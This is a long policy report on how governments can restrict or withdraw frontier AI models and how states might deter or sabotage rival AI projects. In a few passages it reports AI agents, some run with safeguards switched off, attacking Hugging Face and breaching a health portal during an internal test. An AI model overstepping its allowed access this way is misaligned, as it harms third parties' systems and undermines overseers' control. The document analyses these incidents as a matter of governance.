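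OpenAI didn't think its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was Critical under its own framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI complied with the request because it saw this as the surest way to release the models more widely within weeks. It also said such a process should not become the long-term default, since it kept the models from cyber defenders as well as ordinary users.

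CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* cites an Axios report that the administration then approved a broader launch. Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) relies on the same Axios report, which cited one unnamed source, so the two articles are not independent evidence that the government gave permission. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

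OpenAI could legally have refused, but two weeks earlier Commerce had shown what it might do to a company that didn't satisfy it. In July, Kessler was asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the process in Executive Order 14409. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, yet *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

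Delaying GPT-5.6 was a much milder step than withdrawing Fable 5. No customer had yet built a product on GPT-5.6, and the government could test it while the partners used it. The delay was aimed only at misuse by outsiders. Two days after the public release, OpenAI's own agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards switched off, began their attack on Hugging Face during an internal test that the release limits did not cover.

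### Other powers that already exist

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work, and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from industry, a power President Biden's 2023 order used to require developers to report large training runs. A president might try to use the power over facilities to take computing away from a dangerous training run, but Congress designed the Act to make companies produce things, so this would stretch the law about as far as Lutnick's letter stretched export controls.

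Governments can also use their position as customers to pressure developers. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, trying to make the company remove those restrictions, designated it a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. Agencies could also use procurement to reward safety, for example by buying only from developers that allow outside audits, but a company that earns little from government contracts could ignore such a condition.

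The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include a developer's promise of safeguards it does not provide. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order that carries penalties if the company breaks it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes an FTC investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the inquiry seems to be broader. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

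The European Commission has the clearest power to remove a model from the market. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let it request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses can face the fines of up to 3% of turnover described earlier. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. Providers have a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A recall would apply only in the EU, so a model could stay available elsewhere.

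| Power | Speed | Reversibility | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Hours | Commerce can lift it at will; took 18 days in June | Existing statute, but no court has decided whether it covers remote access |
| Informal US request | Immediate if the developer agrees | Easy; 13 days for GPT-5.6 | None needed; depends on the government's other powers |
| US procurement | Fast for new contracts | A new contract is easy, but lost trust and lawsuits may last | Strong for the government's own purchases; Anthropic is contesting its blacklisting |
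| Defense Production Act | Fast for orders and information | The president can withdraw an order | Clear for production and information, doubtful for stopping a model |
| FTC action | Months or years | Slow; orders often last 20 years | Clear for broken promises, less so for dangerous capabilities |
| EU AI Act | Probably weeks or months | The Commission can end a restriction | Explicit, with a hearing and court review |

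The fastest powers have the weakest legal basis or the fewest checks. When harm could occur within days, only the export control letter and the informal request look quick enough, and the request works only if the developer agrees. The EU's process would suit a danger that officials can foresee months ahead.

"Reversible" in the table also describes the intervention, not its effects. Commerce could restore customers' access to Fable 5, but it couldn't undo the effects of the 19 days that defenders and businesses went without it.

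### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration has also asked companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The Cato Institute has analysed what it calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and leading AI companies released. In it, companies promise to do four things: put "robust internal controls" on their models, empower an internal team to apply them, hire an external auditor to check both, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditors' reports. This is almost certainly the accord under another name, because the contents match and NDTV Profit's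 report on the signing in September also described four steps and quoted the words "robust internal control". However, the Joint Commitment could be an annex or companion to the accord.

Cato thinks the approach has advantages. Auditors might find a weakness before anyone is harmed, and companies can choose auditors without waiting for the government to license them. Because the promises are public, the FTC might be able to enforce them as it would any other claim a company makes to its customers. It would have no such promise to enforce against a new developer that never signed the voluntary accord.

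The document does not specify who judges whether controls are "robust", what penalties the government may use, or whether a clean audit protects a company from further action. A developer could pass its audit and still receive an export control letter. Even a good audit might miss the danger. OpenAI had monitoring and on-call staff before the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor could have confirmed that both existed without learning that the staff would let the test continue.

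In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. The force must produce a report within 120 days. Cato reports that its vice chair, Emil Michael, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". This suggests a different trigger from the ones in Lutnick's letters. In June, Commerce claimed to be responding to a danger from particular models, but whether a company cooperates does not determine whether its models are dangerous.

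### What new laws would add

Congress could repair the export control route, replace it or add a separate testing regime. The Remote Access Security Act would partly repair it by letting BIS control remote access to items already subject to export rules. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. If it became law, Commerce would no longer have to argue that a chat with a model is an export, but it would still have to show that the model is a controlled item. The bill also would not specify which capabilities are too dangerous for developers to share.

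Mayer Brown suggests a way to do that without a new law. BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and place models that have them in 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then face the same rule. Classifications in this category lapse after a year unless the government extends or replaces them, which would suit AI, where thresholds go out of date quickly.

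The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, would give the Department of Energy access to models and code. It would also require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a federal evaluation programme, and forbid them to deploy a model unless they complied.

| Proposal | What it covers | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
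| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign remote access to items under export control | Access without a required licence | Commerce | Existing export penalties, up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Published export control on models | Any model with the listed features | A model meets the published description | Commerce, with other departments | As above |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Failure to take part in the evaluation programme | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |

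The third proposal would impose by far the heaviest routine burden, but it would penalize developers only for avoiding the tests. A company could take part, learn that its model was good at designing pathogens, and still deploy it unless officials could stop it under another power. The export proposals would let the government restrict a model because of its capabilities, but would give officials no new way to discover those capabilities. Because they concern foreigners, neither would help much against a danger that starts within the developer itself.

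Other proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the AEGIS Act, which Anthropic drafted. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay setting out what he wanted from such a law. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks in light of a third-party assessment. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

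A power that begins at deployment may come too late for dangers that arise during internal use, such as theft of the weights or the attack on Hugging Face. A law could cover these cases by defining deployment to include internal use, or by setting an earlier checkpoint, such as the first time a model runs unsupervised on the developer's own systems. The earlier the checkpoint, the less anyone will know about the model, so more interventions will be false alarms.

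### Who should decide

The administration wants to leave the decision to officials mainly because they can act quickly and flexibly. A jailbreak can spread in hours, while Congress takes years to pass a law and agencies take months to write a rule. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In June, officials acted on the day they contacted the company. They also adjusted the order as they learned more, which a rigid statute might have prevented.

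Keith Self, a Republican like Kessler, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply equally to all. The four members who wrote to Lutnick had asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back. A developer would need the same answers to know whether its next release could face a similar order.

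The Cato Institute worries most that a president could abuse the power to remove models by punishing a company whose models seem "woke" or biased. It argues that the executive can remove a model without publishing reasons, meeting any set threshold or allowing an appeal, and that a company can't turn to the courts when the reasoning is unpublished. That last claim is somewhat overstated, since Legion LegalTech did sue. But a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did, and a negotiated settlement leaves no ruling for the next company to rely on.

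There was some reason to suspect favouritism in June. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that politics was the whole explanation, although the government made a request to OpenAI, whereas it had threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Fable 5 was also already public, unlike GPT-5.6, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference in treatment was due to that.

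Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a model. It argued on 12 June that officials should use that power through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Both positions leave open who should judge the technical facts. Amodei's third-party assessors would be more independent of politics than a cabinet secretary, but developers might pay them, and they may lack clearance to see intelligence on foreign attackers. CAISI has the clearance and the expertise, but it is part of the department that issued the order. According to Just Security, one-off private orders may be the only tool Commerce has unless the government accepts broader safety rules.

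A law could preserve speed without open-ended discretion by letting officials impose a short hold immediately but requiring them to justify any extension. If such a law had allowed Commerce to suspend Fable 5 for 14 days, Commerce would have had until 26 June to show a judge or a panel with security clearance that the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get from Kimi K2.7 or Claude Haiku 4.5. If it had succeeded, the suspension would have continued with a much stronger legal basis. Otherwise, the public would have regained access to Fable 5 about five days sooner, and other developers would have learned what kind of evidence the government needs.

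## Monitoring a rival state's AI projects and deciding when to act

The Commerce Department could force an American company to withdraw a model within hours, but it can't give orders to a laboratory in Beijing. A foreign developer doesn't have to report its internal work to the US government and risks little by misleading American officials. A government therefore learns about a rival state's AI projects from satellite images, trade records, spies, intercepted messages, and tests of models that the rival's companies have released.

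Testing is easiest when a developer publishes its weights, as several leading Chinese companies do, because CAISI can then study the model without asking anyone. But the results give only a lower limit on what the country can do, because a company may be using a stronger model internally, and its government could tell it to keep that model secret. China can learn a good deal about American work from public sources. For example, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, and Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads. Neither government can use public sources to confirm that the other has no secret project.

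Concealment is also harder to overcome abroad. An American developer that hides an incident may have to worry that its own employees will report it. A counter-intelligence service can protect a state project, and anyone who talks to a foreign government about the project risks prosecution for spying. A state may also exaggerate its progress to impress rivals, so officials can't assume that a project is further along than it looks.

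The response is riskier too. Delaying a release at home costs money, whereas disabling another country's data centre is an attack on that country.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will be willing to make such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power held back because the other could still destroy it in return.

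The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state rushes to build it and loses control, every other state is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals, for example by finding the submarines that carry their nuclear missiles. Rivals are threatened either way, so they would rather sabotage the project before it succeeds. Once every state understands this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The authors believe this is already the default situation between the leading AI powers.

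*Superintelligence Strategy* presents an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research and development entirely on its own, as the most worrying development. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder, with milder attacks at the bottom. The last column of the table below adds what an attacker would need to know.

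| Step | Examples | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages, hacking staff's devices | Which companies and people matter |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Which run is dangerous and how to get into its systems |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or power plants, deleting code | Which sites and backups the project depends on |
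| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Exact locations, and whether there are other sites |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI | What the rival values and how it would retaliate |

For the threat of sabotage to deter anyone, each state must be able to tell a rival's bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. The rival must also know that others can detect its project and reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, since one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also expect states to use the threat to demand inspections modeled on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. In a proposal they call speculative, AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code on site and report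 only whether the facility was building a dangerous model.

They also want states to explain their escalation ladders in advance, develop cyberattacks they can use instead of missiles, build large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify those centres. The last idea comes from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which deliberately kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other.

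### Would the threat work?

A red line for AI is much harder to draw than one for a missile launch. The paper itself lists defining escalation thresholds among its "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no purely technical fix. Outsiders would not see full automation of AI research begin on a particular day, even though the idea is clear enough. Even the rapid rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research was spread over months. A state whose AI took over a few more per cent of its research each month could get close to full automation without giving its rivals an obvious occasion to attack.

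It would be dangerous for a government to wait until a rival's project begins recursive self-improvement. If progress became ten times as fast and the government took three months to notice, decide and act, the project would by then have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. The government would therefore have to act before the self-improvement began, on weaker evidence.

MAIM doesn't strictly need a precise threshold. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds the risk from its project unacceptable. That vagueness might persuade a cautious state to stay well clear of danger. But it also lets the most nervous rival decide what counts as aggression, and the state building the AI may not know that rival's limit.

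Hidden and dispersed projects are another difficulty. According to the paper, an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible, and spies, hackers and saboteurs could still get in. This is a good argument against one giant bunker, but a weaker one against a training run spread over many ordinary buildings, of which there are already hundreds. Hackers might stop such a run through software that all the sites share. If they couldn't, the attacker's only remaining option could be to hit many data centres, the most dangerous step on the paper's escalation ladder.

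It is also uncertain how much sabotage would achieve. Training runs often have unpredictable results, which could help an attacker hide sabotage but also makes it hard to know whether the sabotage worked. The target may not realise it was attacked, in which case it has no reason to be deterred. An open attack sends a clearer warning but also leads the target to repair the damage and fix the weakness in its defences. If each attack sets a project back three months, and the attackers need six months to find another way in, the project still makes three months' progress in every six. Stealing the weights doesn't stop the project at all, because the developers still have the original copy.

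The paper compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran kept enriching uranium afterwards, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that sabotage would permanently end a rival's programme. They say the resulting stalemate may postpone superintelligence.

Sabotage could also start a war. "Superintelligence Strategy" says physical strikes are probably unnecessary and suggests that a well-understood escalation ladder could keep states from misreading each other. But covert sabotage is designed to look like an accident, so states may mistake real accidents for sabotage. A government whose largest training run fails during a diplomatic crisis might wrongly conclude that it was attacked and retaliate.

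More broadly, Hendrycks and his co-authors defend their proposal by arguing that the alternatives are worse. They argue that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. A US "Manhattan Project" for artificial superintelligence (ASI), they say, would be visible to satellites and would invite attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a later claim by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest also show how far experts disagree about the likelihood of a preventive conflict over AI, placing Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

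There is no good public evidence that MAIM already operates. American companies have announced rapid progress in automating AI research, and China's known responses have been diplomatic and commercial. Sabotage would be covert, so it may have happened without leaving public evidence. But the lack of public evidence is a reason to doubt that deterrence is in place, because the theory requires each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. Neither government appears to have announced what would make it attack.

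### Why a state might attack before it is in danger

A preventive attack targets a threat that is still developing. The usual explanation is a shift in power. A rising state may promise to behave well, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise once it is strong. Its rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell, a political scientist cited by Patell and Guest, showed in 2006 that this can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

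A simple version of the calculation uses five quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the project gives the rival a decisive advantage, *r* the chance that the rival would then use it to threaten the other state's survival, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this. *L* is the loss if the threat comes true, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when:

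*s* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*

With *L* at 100 units, *q* at 20%, and *r* and *s* both at 50%, the expected benefit is 5 units. A leader who expected an attack to cost 4 would order it, and one who expected it to cost 6 would not. (These numbers are illustrative. The formula also leaves out the danger that the rival loses control of its AI, which doesn't depend on what the rival intends.)

The political scientist James Fearon argues that *q* is small when the other state has nuclear weapons. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. According to the editors' introduction, Fearon thinks AGI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test either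 in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If *q* is 2% instead of 20%, the benefit of attacking falls from 5 units to 0.5.

Fearon is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine whole societies. Sabotage between great powers would do little to prevent that.

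In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Even if Fearon is right about *q*, a government could still attack if it believed its rival would soon be able to disarm it. Governments may also not distinguish a rival's companies from the rival state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go at a superhuman level. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American company could therefore exceed a limit that Beijing had set for the US government, without officials in Washington knowing that the limit existed.

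History provides some evidence that leaders seriously consider preventive attacks but do not always carry them out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

A state building advanced AI can try to make attacking it less attractive. The introduction to Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to do so, which Mueller takes from deterrence theory.

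Denial means making an attack likely to fail, by strengthening facilities, hiding them or helping the project recover faster. This lowers *s*, the attacker's chance of success, in the formula. If *s* falls from 50% to 20%, the expected benefit falls from 5 units to 2.

Punishment raises *C* through the threat of retaliation. It works best against an obvious attack such as a missile strike. A victim that can't prove who corrupted its training data will struggle to make a convincing threat, and an attacker may doubt that the victim would risk a war over a small or deniable act of sabotage. Punishment is therefore weakest against the lower steps of the MAIM ladder, which the attacker would probably try first.

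Reassurance means making peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology or letting the rival observe the project. This can lower the rival's estimate of *r*, and also of *q* if the project turns out to be less advanced than the rival feared.

These methods can conflict. Hiding a data centre protects it from attack, but also makes inspections impossible and gives rivals reason to suspect that it houses a dangerous project. MAIM depends on projects remaining vulnerable, so successful denial would undermine it. Opening a project to inspectors reassures the rival but may show it where to strike. A government probably has to decide whether openness or secrecy puts it in greater danger of attack.

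### Ambiguity or speed

Sarah Kreps considers ignorance the greater danger. She argues in her chapter that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states are deeply unsure of each other's abilities and intentions and may miscalculate. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could make the world safer, because states would sooner share an understanding of the risks. In the formula, if a government doesn't know whether *q* is 5% or 50%, it can't tell whether the benefit of attacking is about 1 unit or 12. If it overestimates *q*, it may attack a harmless project.

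Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself the danger, because companies and countries in fierce competition cut corners on safety and security. The consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. Brundage also warns that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

Their disagreement depends partly on how much a faster race raises the risk each year. If a slow race lasts six years with a 2% chance of disaster each year, the total risk is about 11%. A race that takes three years at 4% a year has almost the same total risk. On these figures, speeding up is worthwhile only if it less than doubles the annual risk.

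Kreps's argument also depends on progress being both fast and transparent. In 2026, progress was fast, but the US government's testing framework and some of Anthropic's evidence stayed secret. The editors similarly caution that competition may make states less willing to share information even after AGI arrives. The evidence so far seems to favour Brundage, but it comes mostly from companies, not from governments facing a crisis.

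### Why ordinary arms control fits badly

States have often dealt with this kind of uncertainty by agreeing on limits and inspecting each other. But in the collection's final chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI often use the same models and chips. To check that a data centre isn't doing forbidden military work, inspectors might have to see nearly everything it does, including commercial and military secrets. By contrast, nuclear weapons programmes need distinctive facilities that do little else, so inspectors can examine them without seeing the rest of the economy.

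Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on features that distinguish military from civilian systems, such as verifiable watermarks, different hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join so that they could charge governments higher prices, keep access to large markets or get help with the cost of compliance.

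This would be useful if a state wanted to know whether a rival had put AI into its weapons. It would help less against the project MAIM is meant to stop, because a company could automate AI research for purely commercial reasons and correctly label the system civilian. The AI inspectors Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would address this more directly, since they would report a verdict without revealing the code. Both sides would still have to trust the inspecting system, and each would have reason to suspect the other of tampering with it.

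### How a state could show restraint

If inspections are too intrusive, a state could try to reassure its rivals about its intentions. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. They define "restraint" as deciding not to threaten the survival of other countries, even with AI that would make it easy. The United States could show restraint and still build the most powerful AI in the world. In their terms, a country has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it can get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They call using that advantage to destroy another country's independence "trampling".

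A promise alone is weak evidence of peaceful intent. If breaking it would do 10 units of damage to a government's reputation, but dominating its rivals would bring 1,000 units of benefit, an aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one. International relations scholars therefore look for costly signals, which an aggressive state would be unwilling or unable to copy. One kind is "tying hands", in which a government arranges to face consequences if it breaks its word. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would object if the government broke the promise.

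Powerful AI weakens such signals in two ways. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that penalties that matter today may be trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to. The second, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change. Officials leave office, so a rival might fear the next president even if it fully believes the current one. Those who stay may become more ambitious when they see what they could do.

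The paper also discusses "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it. These are stronger in principle because they don't depend on anyone's future intentions. The proposed measures range from writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications (documents that describe how a model should behave) to hardware that keeps AI from having certain capabilities, and some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A specification would be easy to publish but hard for China to rely on, since developers already run internal versions of their models with fewer restrictions.

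Patell and Guest think restraint is hard to demonstrate if a rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, but easier if the rival is unsure. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 30%, the chance that the United States would then get it at 50%, and the chance that it would use it to trample China at 40%. The overall chance of China being trampled this way is 6%. A signal that halved only the last estimate would reduce it to 3%. With the earlier values for *s* and *L*, the benefit of attacking would fall from 3 units to 1.5. If an attack was expected to cost 2, the signal would prevent it without having to convince Beijing that the United States was harmless.

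Restraint addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM, though. A promise not to dominate China would not reassure Chinese leaders that an American company will keep control of its AI. They would need evidence about safety as well as intentions.

The political signals have also been mixed. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* ("US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents", 2026), a Greek report on the September summit, notes that President Trump has called beating China the priority in the AI race. Patell and Guest argue that the United States has its own reason for restraint, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to it even if it won.

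### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The two governments took a more modest step in September 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a Washington summit to further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the governments had held a first AI dialogue before the summit, during trade talks in the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange. The American text has "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026".

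Neither side has defined what counts as an incident. InfoCom found no start date for the channel or explanation of what information the two countries would share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach would probably meet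 Triolo's test but not Chan's.

Triolo also said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, which US federal law does not do. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal instead of the Australian one, and the company had taken as long to report it, Washington could have been unaware of the breach for 12 weeks and so unable to warn Beijing over a hotline.

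The channel could still reduce one of the dangers of MAIM. A Chinese agency that found an American AI agent in its network might take it for the start of a sabotage campaign, and Washington could prevent retaliation by promptly explaining that it was an accident. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered sabotage would say the same thing. The channel also doesn't let either side inspect the other's projects, so it helps much more with accidents than with detecting a secret bid for superintelligence.

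The wider dialogue could be more informative. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing methods would not require either side to hand over a model or its test results.

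Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing this both as a rule for "any military decisions" and as one for "major" operations, which would cover far fewer cases. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but doesn't mention a military rule. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote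 access to advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed.

The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have been the exchange promised in September. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the date of the next round and said officials were preparing it through the trade talks. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

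## Staying out by default and stepping in during a crisis

A government with a strategy of minimal engagement involves itself in AI development as little as it can. Under crisis-triggered engagement, it also stays out by default but intervenes once a defined danger or an emergency appears. Foreign-policy scholars have long debated a similar choice for the US military, which can keep forces abroad permanently or send them only when a threat arises. Their doctrines concern armies and alliances and apply to AI companies only by analogy, but they are useful because the advocates of staying out had to explain what a state should watch, when it should act and what it should have ready.

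### Restraint, offshore balancing and selective engagement

The political scientist Barry Posen thinks the United States uses force too often and gets little security in return. In *A Grand Strategy of Restraint* (2008), he wants it to play a smaller part in regional security and let other countries balance each other's power. The United States would watch for a regional power strong enough to threaten its neighbours and, eventually, American interests. It would keep the ability to help but be "stingy" with that help, so that other countries organised and spent their own money first.

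Posen expects restraint to save money and lives. He put the direct cost of the Iraq war at half a trillion dollars, and his later book *Restraint* argues for cutting US defence spending, according to MIT News. He also expects a more distant United States to have more influence, because allies who take its protection for granted do little to earn it. Some become "reckless drivers" who take risks at American expense. But Posen does not rule out all use of force. He supported the overthrow of the Taliban and would let the United States join humanitarian interventions by large coalitions with an international mandate.

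Offshore balancing has a more specific trigger for intervention. In *The Case for Offshore Balancing*, Mearsheimer and Walt (2016) argue that the United States should watch the distribution of power in Europe, Northeast Asia and the Persian Gulf for a potential hegemon, a state that could dominate its region. They see no reason to keep American forces in a region without one. If one emerges, its neighbours should try to contain it first. The United States should come "onshore" only if they can't, and leave as soon as possible.

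Mearsheimer and Walt's account of the Persian Gulf shows how much preparation staying out can involve. After the shah of Iran fell in 1979, the Carter administration began building a Rapid Deployment Force that could reach the region from outside. US forces stayed offshore until 1990, when Iraq seized Kuwait. Mearsheimer and Walt expect the strategy to reduce defence spending, American deaths and the resentment that feeds terrorism. They argue that the United States came out of both world wars stronger because it had waited to enter them.

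Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, would intervene even later. He would end US military commitments in Europe, Japan and South Korea, and make the United States only the "balancer of last resort". He doubts that even a state dominating all of Eurasia would threaten America's core security, because the United States has nuclear weapons. He would keep the option to intervene partly because new military technology could weaken nuclear deterrence, and partly because a dominant state might use its power to coerce the United States diplomatically. Layne estimated that the strategy would need a defence budget of 2% to 2.5% of national income, but the main benefit he hopes for is staying out of a war between great powers.

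The political scientist Robert Art has advocated selective engagement, which keeps substantial forces in the same three regions to stop trouble from starting. The state watches these regions from inside and needs no trigger for sending forces, because they are already there. Mearsheimer and Walt say supporters see this as cheap insurance, since the United States would not have to come to the rescue after a war broke out. They object that the commitment tends to grow, and that American forces in Europe did not prevent the Balkan wars of the 1990s or the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia.

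### The case for staying engaged

In *Don't Come Home, America*, Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth defend "deep engagement", which combines alliances, forces abroad and leadership of international institutions. They argue that abandoning allies, closing bases and shedding personnel on a large scale would be extremely hard to reverse and would greatly raise the cost of any later intervention. They do not claim that deep engagement always costs less than returning in a crisis.

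Most advocates of withdrawal avoid this problem by keeping forces that could return, but keeping them reduces the savings. Two Cato Institute analysts, cited by Brooks and colleagues, estimated that ending every US security guarantee and cutting the armed forces to match would save about $900 billion over ten years. The savings from milder versions are unclear, because host countries already pay many of the infrastructure costs of American bases and because forces that must fight from far away may need more expensive equipment. Brooks and colleagues expected defence spending under the existing strategy to fall below 3% of GDP by 2017, which is at most about one percentage point more than Layne's budget.

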